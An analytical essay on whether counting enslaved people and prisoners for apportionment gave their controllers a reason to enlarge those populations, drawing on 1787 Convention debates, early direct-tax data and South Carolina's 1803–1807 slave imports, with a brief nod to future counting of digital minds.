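# Did counting controlled populations give their controllers a reason to enlarge them?

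## How a counting rule could reward enlarging a population

Apportionment divides legislative seats among states or districts by population, so governments have to decide whom to count and where. In the United States, the counted population has always been larger than the electorate. Children and prisoners add to the representation of the place where the census counts them, although they do not vote there.

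Some of the people in such counts live under someone else's control. Before the Civil War, Southern states gained seats in Congress for the people their citizens enslaved. Today, districts with prisons gain population from inmates, most of whom cannot vote. A controller is the person, firm, town or state that both decides how a group lives and speaks politically in its place. A representational credit is the extra seats or votes that a place or controller gains from the count. Since 1787, critics have charged that such credits give controllers a reason to want more people under their control. The same charge could apply if a government ever counted digital minds for seats, votes or payments. Digital minds are computer systems that have, or that people treat as having, a mind whose interests matter morally.

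### The two counting rules

The three-fifths clause of the US Constitution gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus "three fifths of all other Persons", meaning enslaved people. The same count set the state's share of any direct tax, a federal tax divided among the states by population. It also affected presidential elections, because a state's electoral votes equal its senators plus its House members. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (2022), the fraction came from a 1783 proposal for sharing federal expenses. In those earlier disputes over expenses, Southerners had argued that enslaved people were property and should not be counted. By 1787 the count would determine seats as well as taxes, and Southern delegates wanted enslaved people included. The historian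 Nathaniel Green, in Commonplace's *Not “Three-Fifths of a Person”*, found that people at the time usually described the clause as a ratio, with five enslaved people counting as much as three free ones. The popular claim that it made each enslaved person "three-fifths of a person" is therefore misleading.

The census counts people at their usual residence, a rule that dates from the first census act, of 1790. The Census Bureau defines a usual residence as the place where a person lives and sleeps most of the time, so it counts prisoners at the prison. When the Bureau reviewed the rule for the 2020 census, 77,863 of the 77,887 comments it received about prisoners asked it to count them at their home addresses. It declined, explaining in the Federal Register (2018) that most people in prison live and sleep there most of the time. Drawing districts from these counts gives the other residents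 of a district with a prison more weight than voters elsewhere. Critics call this prison gerrymandering.

Counting enslaved people gave the South extra weight in both the House and the Electoral College. The historian Patrick Rael calculated in *A Compact for the Good of America?* that the Southern states held 30 of the 65 seats in the first House, or 46 percent, and would have held 18 of 44, or 41 percent, had the Constitution left enslaved people out. After the 1790 census, the South had one electoral vote for every 20,525 free people, and the North had one for every 25,590.

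The prison credit took much longer to matter. *A changing country needs a changing census* (Peter Wagner, 2004) points out that the early census was used only to divide House seats among the states, so it made no difference where within a state prisoners were held. In the 1960s the Supreme Court required districts of roughly equal population, which tied local political weight to the census count. The number of prisoners then rose almost sixfold, from 214,336 in 1964 to 1,215,800 in 2020, according to figures collected in *Prison Gerrymandering in the Context of One Person, One Vote* (Emery and Royer, 2025).

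Counting inmates as residents of a ward gives more weight to the votes of its other residents. Concord, New Hampshire, for example, has about 44,000 people in ten wards, so each ward should hold about 4,400. Ward 5 contains two prisons with 1,379 inmates, which leaves 3,021 other residents. They have the same representation as 4,400 people in any other ward, and Emery and Royer put the extra weight of each vote at 45 percent. In a more extreme case, a candidate won a city council ward in Iowa with two write-in votes. The ward had roughly 1,400 people, of whom only 58 were not in prison.

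Almost none of these inmates can vote. Herzig (2026), in *Prison Gerrymandering Distorts Representation*, reports that 48 states bar people in prison from voting and that the other two, Maine and Vermont, have them vote absentee from their last home address. Nineteen states have taken some action against prison gerrymandering, and sixteen of them count prisoners at their home addresses when drawing state legislative districts.

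In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed revising the federal rule with new residence criteria for the 2030 census. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Bureau stressed that the courts allow it wide discretion over what "usual residence" means. The proposal would leave most noncitizens without green cards out of the apportionment count. The Census Project reported in *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) that the public had submitted nearly 150,000 comments by the November 2 deadline, most of them opposed. The draft would still count prisoners at the facility, as Aleks Kajstura (2026) of the Prison Policy Initiative, a group that campaigns against prison gerrymandering, noted in objecting to it.

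### Five ways to raise a count

A controller, or a politician who benefits from a controlled group, can raise the number of people credited to a place in five ways:

- Births or creation. Under American slavery the child of an enslaved mother was also enslaved, so every birth added to the count. For digital minds the equivalent would be making or copying one.
- Importation, which brings people under control from outside the country.
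- Retention, which means holding people who would otherwise leave. A state can lengthen prison sentences, forbid owners to free the people they enslave, or obstruct workers who want to move away.
- Transfer of people from elsewhere in the same country, as when a prison system sends inmates from a city to a rural county.
- Boundary drawing, which takes in a controlled group that is already there. After the 2020 census the Concord city council redrew its wards so that the two prisons passed from Ward 3 to Ward 5. No prisoner had to move.

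Ways of raising a count differ in whether they enlarge the controlled population as a whole. Births and importation do, and so does imprisoning people who would otherwise have stayed free. Longer confinement does too, because a prisoner who serves ten years instead of five is counted for twice as long. Other kinds of retention may not. A state that stops a laborer from moving to the next state keeps its own count higher and its neighbor's lower, but the total stays the same. Transfers and new boundaries also only change where people are counted.

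Much of the evidence cited to show that counting rules reward enlarging a population is about rearranging an existing one. A council that draws a ward around a prison may well value the credit for the prisoners (it may also just be following a river or a road), but it has not caused anyone to be imprisoned. Moving a line on a map also costs almost nothing, while buying people, or guarding and feeding them for extra years, costs a great deal. A credit large enough to motivate redrawing a boundary could therefore easily be too small to motivate enlarging the population.

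### What one more person was worth

After the first two censuses, Congress gave each state one House member for every 33,000 people, counted by the constitutional formula. Each enslaved person added 0.6 to that count, so 55,000 enslaved people (33,000 / 0.6) were enough for one seat.

A similar calculation was in print before the Constitution took effect. Green recounts in Commonplace that in 1788 an essayist who signed himself An American told Virginians their enslaved population would count as 168,000 and bring them five and a half votes. That figure was three-fifths of the actual enslaved population of 280,000. At the Constitution's ratio of one member for every 30,000 people, 168,000 would bring 5.6 seats.

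A planter who bought 50 people from abroad in 1802 added 50 × 0.6 = 30 to his state's count. At 33,000 people per House seat, that was worth 1/1,100 of a seat. This is only an average, because Congress at the time used the Jefferson method, which divides each state's count by 33,000 and drops the remainder. The purchase changed the state's number of seats only if its count was already within 30 of the next multiple of 33,000.

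The planter also had to share the thousandth of a seat with other voters. Congress's 1802 apportionment law, *An Act for the apportionment of Representatives among the several States*, gave South Carolina eight of 141 House members. A ninth would have answered to every voter in the state or in a new district, including voters who enslaved nobody. If we suppose 10,000 voters with equal influence, the buyer paid the whole purchase price for a personal share of about one part in eleven million of a House seat.

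The credit for each person also shrank over time. U.S. Census Bureau's *Apportionment Legislation 1790 - 1830* lists the ratios that Congress set through the 1830 census, and a note to the printed 1802 act adds the one for 1840. Dividing each by 0.6 gives the number of enslaved people behind one seat:

| Census | Counted people per House seat | Enslaved people per seat | Average gain from 50 enslaved people |
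|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 and 1800 | 33,000 | 55,000 | 1/1,100 of a seat |
| 1810 | 35,000 | 58,333 | 1/1,167 |
| 1820 | 40,000 | 66,667 | 1/1,333 |
| 1830 | 47,700 | 79,500 | 1/1,590 |
| 1840 | 70,680 | 117,800 | 1/2,356 |

These tiny fractions are consistent with the dozen or so extra seats that Rael attributes to the clause, because the seats came from the whole enslaved population and the fractions describe what one buyer could add to it. Every free voter in the state benefited from the credit whether or not he bought anyone, so a planter who cared about his state's power did best to let his neighbors do the buying. Economists call this a collective action problem. A reward to a state may therefore fail to motivate the individuals who would have to pay for it, even when all of them want the reward.

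The incentive could still influence someone who decides for many people at once. A legislature that opened its ports to slave ships could add thousands to the count with a single vote and leave the planters to pay for them. The effect per resident is also larger in small places. In a ward with 58 free residents and more than 1,300 prisoners, each free resident has a great deal of extra weight. But a ward council doesn't sentence anyone or run the prison. The incentive should be strongest where those who gain representation can also decide how many people to control, and where someone else bears most of the expense. How often that happened has to be determined case by case.

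### Four questions for each case

Arithmetic alone shows that the counting rules shifted political weight. For prisons, Prison Policy Initiative's *Information about National Academies report* records that a National Research Council panel called the evidence of inequities in redistricting "compelling" in a 2006 report that the Census Bureau had requested. But a rule can distort representation badly without causing anyone to enslave or imprison one more person. To test whether the rules had that effect, it helps to ask the same four questions of each case.

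A prediction that a counting rule would lead controllers to enlarge a population shows that people at the time could see the reward, which makes it more likely that controllers saw it too. The prediction is stronger evidence if it predates the behavior, because nobody could have fitted it to the facts afterward. But the people who made such predictions, like the New York opponent of the Constitution who wrote as Brutus in 1787, were often arguing against the rule and had reason to describe its consequences at their worst. Their predictions also don't show that anyone acted on the incentive.

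The most direct evidence of motive is a controller's admission that he wanted the credit, especially in a private letter. Public speeches are harder to use. A politician who wanted cheap labor might talk about seats in Congress to win over voters who had no use for the labor, and one who wanted the seats might talk about something else. The exact content of an admission also matters. When the Iowa councilman who won with two votes was asked whether the prisoners in his ward were his constituents, he answered, "They don't vote, so, I guess, not really." Emery and Royer quote this as evidence that prisoners go unrepresented. It is good evidence of that, but not of whether he wanted more prisoners in his ward.

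The best test of cause is whether behavior changed when the credit changed, and the record offers several chances to apply it. By the ratios in the table, the credit for each enslaved person fell by more than half between 1800 and 1840. The census fixes the count for ten years, so a controller seeking the credit should have added people faster before a census than after it. New York and Maryland stopped crediting prisoners to prison districts for the redistricting that followed the 2010 census, and the prisons and their payrolls stayed where they were. A change in behavior at such moments would be hard to explain by anything but the credit, provided that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. In the slave states, cotton prices and the supply of land were usually changing too. A lack of change is weaker evidence, because the effect might be too small to detect, or it might have worked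 through one early decision, such as where to build a prison, that nobody later reversed.

Financial motives may explain the behavior equally well. Enslaved people did unpaid work, and their owners could sell them and their children. Prisons promise jobs, which rural towns wanted. Emery and Royer argue that representatives of prison districts have an incentive to push for longer sentences "because of the financial and political benefits of incarceration". If both benefits favor the same policy in the same places, a legislator's vote for it doesn't show which one mattered. Likewise, a planter's purchase of people in 1802 doesn't show which motive mattered, since planters in Brazil and the Caribbean were buying captives too, with no comparable credit in a national legislature. The credit might still have tipped a close vote or given a profitable policy a more respectable defense. Cases where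 the motives conflict are more informative, such as when controllers gave up money to keep people in the count, or turned down people who would have raised the count but were unprofitable.

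## What was predicted in 1787 and 1788

At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia in the summer of 1787, four delegates charged that the three-fifths clause would encourage slaveholders to acquire more people. Opponents of ratification repeated the charge in print that winter. They all had the slave trade from Africa in mind. Under the Articles of Confederation, the constitution then in force, each state decided whether to admit slave ships, so a state could raise its count by importing people.

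### The charge in the Convention

William Paterson of New Jersey objected to counting enslaved people on July 9, 1787, while the delegates were discussing how to divide House seats among the states. James Madison of Virginia recorded the speech in *Monday, July 9*, part of his notes on the Convention. Paterson regarded enslaved people as property, "entirely at the will of the master." Since Virginia gave a man no extra votes for the people he enslaved, Paterson saw no reason for Virginia to get extra votes in Congress for them. He added that he was against "such an indirect encouragement of the slave trade." The next three speakers, including Madison, did not answer that remark and argued about whether wealth should count toward representation.

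Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania went further two days later. Madison's *Wednesday, July 11* records him saying that he had to do injustice either to the Southern states or to human nature, and that he would do it to the Southern states. He could never "give such encouragement to the slave trade" as representation for enslaved people would. He added in the same sentence that he did not believe those states would ever join a union that deprived them of the trade. He therefore expected them to want the trade even without the seats, which would be an added inducement. The three-fifths proposal lost that day by six states to four, but the vote is a poor measure of support for his argument because South Carolina, whose delegates had just tried to have enslaved people counted in full, also voted no.

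On July 12 Morris proposed that taxation be in proportion to representation. When others objected that this rule could not work for duties on trade, he limited it to direct taxes. Madison reports in *Thursday, July 12* that William Davie of North Carolina then threatened to end the negotiation, saying his state would never join unless the count included at least three-fifths of its enslaved people. James Wilson of Pennsylvania suggested that the proposal would cause less offense if enslaved people were counted for taxation and representation followed taxation. The Convention approved that version by six states to two, with two delegations divided. Twelve days later Morris wanted to drop the tax rule, saying he had meant it only "as a bridge to assist us over a gulf." The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the remark in *Springer v. United States* (1881) and identified the gulf as the South's claim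 to representation based on its enslaved people. The tax link got the delegates past a deadlock, but nobody in these July debates proposed it as a restraint on the growth of slavery.

The charge became more serious in August, because a committee had drafted a clause forbidding Congress to prohibit or tax the importation of enslaved people. *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade*, compiled by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC), contains the speeches that followed. On August 8 Rufus King of Massachusetts said he could never agree to let enslaved people be "imported without limitation & then be represented." The draft also banned taxes on exports, so the South would gain seats from new captives while the crops they grew yielded no tax revenue for the common defense. King demanded that either the representation or the ban on export taxes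 be dropped.

Morris spoke the same day, moving to insert the word "free" before "inhabitants" in the rule for representation. He said that a Georgian or South Carolinian who went to Africa and tore people from their families would "have more votes" than a citizen of Pennsylvania or New Jersey who was horrified by the practice. The draft left Southerners free to import people, and in his view it also encouraged them to do so "by an assurance of having their votes" increased in proportion. Only New Jersey supported the motion. Roger Sherman of Connecticut called the slave trade iniquitous but considered representation settled, and Wilson thought the motion premature, so some of the ten delegations that voted no may not have disagreed with the prediction.

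On August 21, 1787, Luther Martin of Maryland argued that because five enslaved people would count as three free men, a clause protecting importation "wd. leave an encouragement to this trafic." He wanted Congress to have the power to prohibit or tax the trade.

Morris and Martin disagreed, perhaps without noticing, about who would receive the extra votes. Morris described a man who sailed to Africa and came home with more votes, but the seats went to the state, so an importer would have shared them with its other voters. Martin's wording fits the rule better, because he didn't say the importer would get the votes, and the state governments did control the ports.

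### What Southern delegates answered

John Rutledge of South Carolina replied to Martin at once that he "did not see how the importation of slaves could be encouraged by this section," meaning the section that protected imports. He had a point about that section taken by itself, since leaving a port open gives nobody a new reason to use it. But Martin had complained about the combination of open ports and extra seats, and Rutledge, at least in Madison's record, did not mention the seats. "Interest alone is the governing principle with Nations," he said, and he argued that Northern shipowners would benefit from more enslaved people because their ships would carry the crops.

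South Carolina's delegates most often said that they wanted the slave trade for labor. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney said that his state and Georgia "cannot do without slaves." In July he had said that South Carolina exported £600,000 worth of goods in one year, all produced by enslaved people. His colleague Pierce Butler argued that an enslaved worker in South Carolina produced as much as a free one in Massachusetts, and that a government founded to protect property should give the two equal representation.

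These delegates were equally open about wanting the people they already enslaved to count toward seats, and they described those seats as security. Pinckney did not want slave property "exposed to danger" under the new government. Edmund Randolph of Virginia said he lamented that such property existed, but he thought its holders would insist on a guaranteed place in the count, since some delegates plainly meant to exclude enslaved people altogether. George Mason, also of Virginia, expected the people of the South and West to outnumber those of the North within a few years, and he wanted a fixed census rule so that the North could not keep its majority. So Southerners did connect future population with future power. However, Mason thought this growth was already coming and did not mention any need to import people to produce it. He thought counting enslaved people in full would be unjust,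 even though it would have favored his own state.

Mason also attacked the slave trade, which is hard to explain if seats were the main reason to import people. Each imported person would have added as much to Virginia's count as to South Carolina's, yet Virginia had already prohibited importation. On August 25 the Convention voted to extend the protection of the trade from 1800 to 1808, with Virginia one of four states opposed. Three days earlier, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut had suggested an economic reason. He said the enslaved population of Virginia and Maryland was growing so fast that raising people there cost less than importing them, while planters in the "sickly rice swamps" farther south needed to import them. Pinckney added that Virginia had more enslaved people than it wanted, and that their value would rise if imports stopped.

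On this account, the two states divided according to whether their planters were likely to buy or sell enslaved people, as a profit motive would lead them to do. Virginians may still have cared about House seats, since births raised their count without any imports. The three-fifths clause rewarded births and imports alike, but none of the critics in the Convention seems to have objected to that. Their prediction covered imports and overlooked births, which Ellsworth described as the cheaper way to enlarge the enslaved population.

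There was also some confusion over what "encouragement" meant. Wilson pointed out on August 22 that the draft taxed every import except enslaved people, which he called "a bounty on that article." His complaint was about money, so the delegates could fix it without changing how enslaved people were counted. They allowed a duty of up to ten dollars a person. The committee that settled the matter left the allocation of seats unchanged. Martin, who sat on it, explained its bargain in *Genuine Information VII* (1788). New England's delegates accepted the slave trade for a limited time, and in return the Southern states gave up a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for laws regulating shipping.

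### The charge in print

The Constitution went to the states for ratification in September 1787. According to CSAC, the clause protecting the slave trade was the most controversial of its clauses on slavery. Several writers connected that clause with the count.

*Brutus III*, published in the *New York Journal* on November 15, 1787, asked why people with no share in government should increase the number of representatives. If they counted because they were property, it argued, Northern horses and oxen should count too. It also objected that, during the twenty years in which the Constitution would protect the importation of enslaved people, the Southern states were "to be rewarded by having an increase of members" for "every cargo of these unhappy people" that traders brought in. This was an exaggeration. *A Republican Federalist, no. 5* (1788) calculated that one additional representative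 would require fifty thousand enslaved people, far more than any ship could carry, so each cargo would only move a state a little closer to its next seat.

The same essay attacks the clause without making Brutus's prediction. A Republican Federalist calculated that a state with as many Black as white inhabitants would elect eight representatives for the number of free people that gave Massachusetts five. (Five enslaved people counted as three, so five free and five enslaved residents together counted as eight.) He called the result unequal and unsafe, but his complaint was about the existing population. He did not argue that the extra representatives would encourage anyone to enlarge it.

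Martin gave the fullest account of the incentive, in a series of newspaper articles based on his report to the Maryland legislature. In the fifth, published on January 11, 1788, and reproduced by the document library ConSource, he repeated objections that he said delegates had raised in Philadelphia. According to these objections, counting enslaved people for taxes might be proper because it "had a tendency to discourage slavery," but counting them for representation tended "to make it the interest of the States to continue that infamous traffic." If Martin was right, the overall effect depended on whether taxes or representation mattered more to the states.

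Supporters of the Constitution answered the objection about the slave trade. In *James Wilson in the Pennsylvania Convention*, a speech of December 3, 1787, Wilson said that the Articles of Confederation let states import people for as long as they pleased. The Constitution would let Congress stop them after 1808, and until then the ten-dollar duty would work as a partial prohibition. This was a reasonable defense of the import clause, but it did not address the effect of the count before 1808. Martin, in *Genuine Information VIII* (1788), saw "great reason to believe" that Congress would never use its power, because Americans were growing less sensitive to the rights of others as the Revolution receded. He was wrong, as Congress banned the trade from January 1, 1808, the earliest date the Constitution allowed.

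South Carolinians also heard this argument from Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, who told his colleagues there in January 1788 what Northern opponents of unlimited importation had said. Because the state would have representation for enslaved people, its "influence in government would be increased" by the same imports that left it less able to defend itself (quoted by Green in Commonplace). The objection was mainly about military weakness, but the speech shows that leading men in the state most determined to import people knew that doing so would increase its political influence.

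### Madison's balance of interests

Madison seemed to answer Martin's point about taxes and seats on February 12, 1788, in *The Federalist 54*, one of a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify. Most of the essay is about whether enslaved people belong in the count at all. Madison has an imagined Southerner argue that the law treats an enslaved person partly as property and partly as a person, so a compromise number is appropriate. The Southerner adds that every state counts some inhabitants who cannot vote, and that critics who want enslaved people included when Congress divides taxes can't fairly leave them out when it divides seats. Madison admits that this reasoning may be "a little strained in some points" but says it satisfies him.

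The last paragraph contains a separate argument about incentives. Its steps are:

1. Congress needs an accurate census, and accuracy will depend partly on the cooperation of the states.
2. If the census decided only seats, each state would have an interest in exaggerating its population.
3. If it decided only taxes, each state would be tempted to report too few people.
4. The Constitution uses one count for both, so the states have "opposite interests" that balance each other and make them impartial.

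Madison worried that a state might claim inhabitants it did not have, but he did not discuss whether it might acquire more. The incentives in the two cases differ. Suppose a state invents 10,000 enslaved people. Three-fifths of them, or 6,000, enter the count, and at the Constitution's ratio of one member for every 30,000, the state gains a fifth of a seat. It also owes a larger share of any direct tax, and the invented people do no work that would help pay it. The extra tax might well be enough to deter the state from inflating its count.

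If the state instead imports 10,000 real people, its seats and its tax share rise by the same amounts as before. But their owners can also profit from the rice these people grow and from selling them and their children. A tax just large enough to cancel the appeal of the seats would remove the political reason to import people, which Martin complained about, but not the commercial one.

Even this limited balance depended on Congress levying direct taxes, or at least on the states expecting it to. Several delegates had doubted that Congress would. Madison remarked on July 11 that everyone seemed to expect future revenue to come mainly from imports and exports. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts objected the next day that the plan could not work, because the new government would not be taxing states as states. Ellsworth disagreed, saying that each state's share could be raised in the way the state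 raised its own taxes. On August 8 Morris, who had first proposed linking representation to direct taxation, called it "idle to suppose" that the federal government could collect taxes directly from people scattered over so vast a country.

### How often Congress levied direct taxes

Morris was nearly right. Congress levied no direct tax in its first nine years. In July 1798, during a naval conflict with France, *An Act to lay and collect a direct tax* divided $2 million among the states. Congress did not use the power again until the War of 1812. An act of August 2, 1813, with the same title, raised $3 million, and in January 1815 *An Act to provide additional revenues for defraying the expenses of government* imposed $6 million a year. The war ended soon afterward, and the House took up *A Bill to Reduce the Amount of Direct Tax* for 1816, the last year of the tax. Congress levied the next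 direct tax in August 1861, when *An Act to provide increased Revenue from Imports* set an annual sum of $20 million to help pay for the Civil War.

The state quotas make it possible to estimate what the taxes cost for each enslaved person. Massachusetts, which then included Maine, is a convenient guide because its whole population was free. Its quota in 1798 was $260,435, and the 1790 census had found about 475,000 people there, so the rate was 55 cents for each person in the count. An enslaved person counted as three-fifths, which comes to 33 cents. The same calculation for the other acts, using the latest census each time, gives these figures:

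| Act | Total | Property taxed | State's quota per enslaved person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1798 | $2 million | Houses, land, enslaved people | 33 cents |
| August 1813 | $3 million | Land, houses, enslaved people | 27 cents |
| January 1815 | $6 million a year, reduced for 1816 | Land, houses, enslaved people | 54 cents |
| August 1861 | $20 million a year | Land and houses | 40 cents |

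Before the Civil War, Congress collected direct taxes for only four years: 1798, 1813, 1815 and 1816. Even without the reduction in 1816, the four taxes together would have cost a state at most $1.68 for each enslaved person in its count. The count gave the state extra House seats in every Congress, as well as extra electoral votes, and from 1817 to 1860 no direct tax offset these gains.

The tax of 1861 is a poor test of Madison's idea because eleven slave states had already declared that they were leaving the Union. Congress still assigned them quotas, including $937,551 for Virginia and $363,571 for South Carolina, but by then few slaveholders were basing decisions on their seats in Congress.

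The way Congress collected the earlier taxes weakened the counterweight further. Under the 1798 act, owners paid 50 cents for each enslaved person, and a land tax covered whatever remained of the state's quota after that money and the tax on houses were subtracted. The quota was based on the 1790 census, so an enslaved person born or imported after 1790 added 50 cents to the owner's tax without raising the state's quota. This reduced the total land tax that the state's landowners had to pay. The Supreme Court noted in *Springer*, in a passage reprinted in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, that taxing enslaved people "lessened the burden upon the real estate where slavery existed." The tax gave owners a small reason to hold fewer people, but 50 cents was a twentieth of the import duty that Wilson had called a partial prohibition.

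Nobody in 1788 could have known how rarely Congress would levy direct taxes. A cautious state might have expected them regularly and hesitated to enlarge its count, at least in the early years. However, the delegates who discussed federal revenue mostly expected it to come from trade. After 1816, slaveholders had less reason to fear a direct tax with each decade that passed without one.

### What a prediction by opponents can prove

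Paterson described the incentive before the Convention had agreed on how to count enslaved people, so the argument predates any behavior it might explain. Slaveholders also knew of the argument. Rutledge heard Martin make it, and Pinckney took a version of it home to South Carolina.

Two of the critics had been willing to bargain over the count they attacked. King had defended some representation for Southern wealth on July 9, and Morris had proposed the tax rule that got the three-fifths count adopted. The critics' forecasts were also unreliable in detail, as Brutus's prediction about cargoes and Martin's fears about 1808 show.

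No Southern delegate in these debates said that he wanted to import people in order to gain seats. This is some evidence that none had that motive, since the Convention met behind closed doors and delegates could speak without worrying about voters. But the Southerners were bargaining with Northern delegates who already resented the count, so anyone who did have that motive had good reason to hide it and talk about the need for labor on rice plantations instead. The debates also can't show whether slaveholders later acted on the incentive. Answering that requires evidence of what they did when they had the chance, as they did in South Carolina, where the legislature could open or close the ports to the slave trade by a simple vote until 1808.

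## South Carolina reopens the African slave trade, 1803 to 1807

South Carolina's legislature closed the state to slave ships in March 1787, two months before the Constitutional Convention met, and reopened it in December 1803. It was then the only state that let merchants import captives from Africa until a federal ban took effect on January 1, 1808. The reopening is the closest thing in the record to a direct test of Luther Martin's prediction that the three-fifths clause would give states an interest in continuing the trade.

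### Sixteen years of closed ports

South Carolina's first ban on bringing in enslaved people was a response to debt. *The End of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* (Butler, 2018) describes a state economy that seemed close to a crash after several years of speculation following the Revolutionary War. The law of March 28, 1787, dealt mainly with the recovery of debts, but it also imposed a three-year ban on bringing enslaved people into the state from Africa or a neighboring state. In November 1788 the legislature replaced it with a ban lasting until 1793, which it kept renewing until December 1803.

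By November 1788 the legislators had good reason to know that the ban would reduce their influence in Congress. Enough states had ratified the Constitution to bring it into force, and ten months earlier Charles Cotesworth Pinckney had told his colleagues that imports would increase the state's influence in the new government. They kept the ports closed anyway, through the censuses of 1790 and 1800. They had a further reason to do so from 1791, when enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in revolt. Andy Cabot's *Why may not our country be enriched by that lucrative traffic?* describes how officials in the Carolinas feared that Black refugees from the colony would encourage revolts in their states too.

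South Carolinians had also imported enslaved people on a large scale long before doing so could gain them any seats in a national legislature. The colonial legislature twice set taxes high enough to suppress the trade, in 1740 after a rebellion near the Stono River and in 1764 when the enslaved population was growing very fast. Both times the trade later resumed, and Butler reports that arrivals in the early 1770s were far higher than the port had ever seen. So the credit was not necessary for a large slave trade to South Carolina, and fear or debt could interrupt the trade with or without it.

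### Why the legislature changed its mind

W. E. B. Du Bois, in *The Suppression of the African Slave Trade to the United States* (1896), gave three causes for the repeal of December 17, 1803: smuggling that the state could not stop, the growing certainty that Congress would ban the trade in 1808, and the recent purchase of Louisiana, where planters would want enslaved workers.

The evidence on smuggling comes largely from Thomas Lowndes, a South Carolina congressman who was explaining his state's conduct to an angry House in February 1804. He had an obvious interest in making the repeal look like a formality. Lowndes said the state had been "unable to enforce" its ban, and he believed smugglers had brought in almost as many Africans in the previous year or two as a legal trade would have. A New York member repeated an estimate that 20,000 Africans had been brought into Georgia and South Carolina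 together in twelve months. If these men were even roughly right, the repeal added fewer people to the state's count than the later import figures suggest, because smugglers would have brought in some of the captives anyway.

Cotton farmers in the interior, or up-country, wanted the captives. The cotton gin, which came into use after 1793, had made the crop profitable there, and farmers could start on a small scale. Benjamin Concannon Smith, in *The Black Vomit in Charleston*, cites estimates by the historian Patrick Brady that the up-country population grew from 111,000 in 1790 to 167,000 in 1800, while the coastal lowcountry's population did not change. In the early 1790s so few legislators wanted to reopen the trade that the assembly did not hold roll-call votes on it. By 1802 up-country members thought they had enough votes to try.

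Each imported captive added as much to South Carolina's representation after the 1790 census as after the 1800 census, so this incentive was the same when the legislature was renewing the ban as when it dropped it. The demand for labor had changed, and less time was left to import captives. The deadline might have hurried legislators who wanted seats as much as those who wanted workers, but the seats alone can't explain why a majority formed in 1803 and not in 1793.

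Benjamin Huger, a South Carolina congressman, told the House that the state's whole delegation had opposed the repeal, even though it might have been expected to welcome more seats for the state. The delegation still defended the state's right to pass the repeal. Huger too was speaking under attack, and some members hinted in the same debates that the state might close its ports again if Congress left it alone. Still, this would have been a strange claim to make if the delegation had been known to favor the repeal for the sake of its own influence.

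### How many captives came, and where they went

Customs returns that Senator William Smith of South Carolina read to the Senate in 1820 recorded 39,075 people landed at Charleston from 202 ships from 1804 through 1807. Du Bois, who reprinted the figures, thought it highly probable that the true number was much larger. But the recorded average of 9,769 a year is close to what some members of Congress expected in 1806. They thought a tax of ten dollars a head would raise $100,000 a year, which implies 10,000 captives annually.

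Later historians have raised the total. Andy Cabot uses the figure of 67,000 from James McMillin's *The Final Victims* (2004). That is about a fifth of all the captives sold in the British colonies and states of North America. Nearly 33,000 of the 67,000 arrived in the last year. Concannon Smith puts the total at about 75,000.

At 55,000 enslaved people per House seat, these estimates convert into representation as follows:

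| Captives imported, 1804–1807 | House seats if all had stayed | House seats if half had stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 39,075 (customs returns) | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 67,000 (McMillin) | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 75,000 (Concannon Smith) | 1.36 | 0.68 |

The 1810 census was the first to include these people, and after it the credit for each was about 6 percent smaller. The table also ignores deaths and births before 1810, but it gives the right scale. South Carolina had eight seats, and the largest surge of slave imports in its history was worth about one more seat if the captives stayed in the state.

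Many of the enslaved Africans did not stay in South Carolina, but the sources disagree about how many. The senator said that most of the 39,075 went to the western territories. Butler writes that almost all of the newly enslaved people had moved westward by the end of 1808, though that could include moves to the South Carolina up-country. But Andy Cabot says that Carolina cotton planters bought the large majority, and that the coastal trade from Charleston took about 2,000 people to the Territory of Orleans, the southern part of the Louisiana Purchase. They made up close to 30 percent of everyone brought into the territory as a slave in the four years before the federal ban, so fewer than 7,000 people were brought in altogether.

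That is hard to reconcile with the senator's claim. Even by the customs total, more than 19,500 people would have to have gone to the territories to make up a majority, nearly all of them overland or to places other than Orleans. The senator may also have wanted to shift blame away from his state. His list assigned 88 of the ships to owners or agents from Rhode Island, 91 to Britons and only 13 to natives of Charleston. The enslaved population certainly grew substantially in the interior of the state. *Foreshadowing Vesey* reports that it rose from 2,530 in 1800 to 6,692 in 1820 in Kershaw District, around the cotton town of Camden, though nobody knows how much of this increase came from Africa and how much from the Upper South.

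Some of the captives who reached New Orleans through Charleston never lived in South Carolina. A captain bound for New Orleans could anchor in Charleston harbor beside a ship just in from Africa, buy people from it, and sail on with them as domestic cargo. These captives appeared in the Charleston customs returns but did not add to the state's population. A legislature that wanted more seats in Congress for South Carolina would have had reason to discourage this practice, but merchants profited from it.

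### Shugerman's argument

Jed Shugerman's *The Louisiana purchase and South Carolina's reopening of the slave trade* (2002) makes the strongest case that the pursuit of political power led to the reopening. He argues that the Louisiana Purchase caused it, and that the state's politicians gave up their immediate financial and electoral interests for longer-term benefits to the South as a whole. Concannon Smith reports the reasoning in more detail.

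Lowcountry planters had benefited from the ban on the trade. They already owned large numbers of people, and new captives would reduce the price of each one. The price of rice, their main crop, was slipping, which gave them another reason to keep the supply of labor low. After the United States bought Louisiana, the legislature passed a resolution celebrating the purchase, and less than two weeks later it voted to reopen the trade. Shugerman concludes that lowcountry politicians accepted a loss to "lay the foundations for a stable, thriving slave system in the west" and so spread southern political power.

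If Shugerman is right, the motive was close to the one that critics had predicted in 1787, but on a larger scale. Martin had expected a state to import people to increase its own representation. In Shugerman's account, South Carolina imported people who would strengthen slavery in future states. Once Congress admitted those states, three-fifths of their enslaved inhabitants would count toward House seats, and each state would get two senators regardless of its population. A slaveholder who wanted allies in the Senate would therefore have had a reason to fill the West with plantations even if the Constitution had not counted enslaved people at all. Evidence that South Carolinians wanted southern power in the West would not by itself show that they wanted the three-fifths credit.

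Some Northerners made the connection with the credit at the time. Rael quotes the Boston Federalist George Cabot, who thought it obvious that, with the "federal ratio" operating in new states formed from Louisiana, New England's influence "must be diminished." So the argument was available to anyone who followed national politics. But Cabot opposed the Louisiana Purchase, and his remark is not evidence of why a majority in South Carolina voted as it did.

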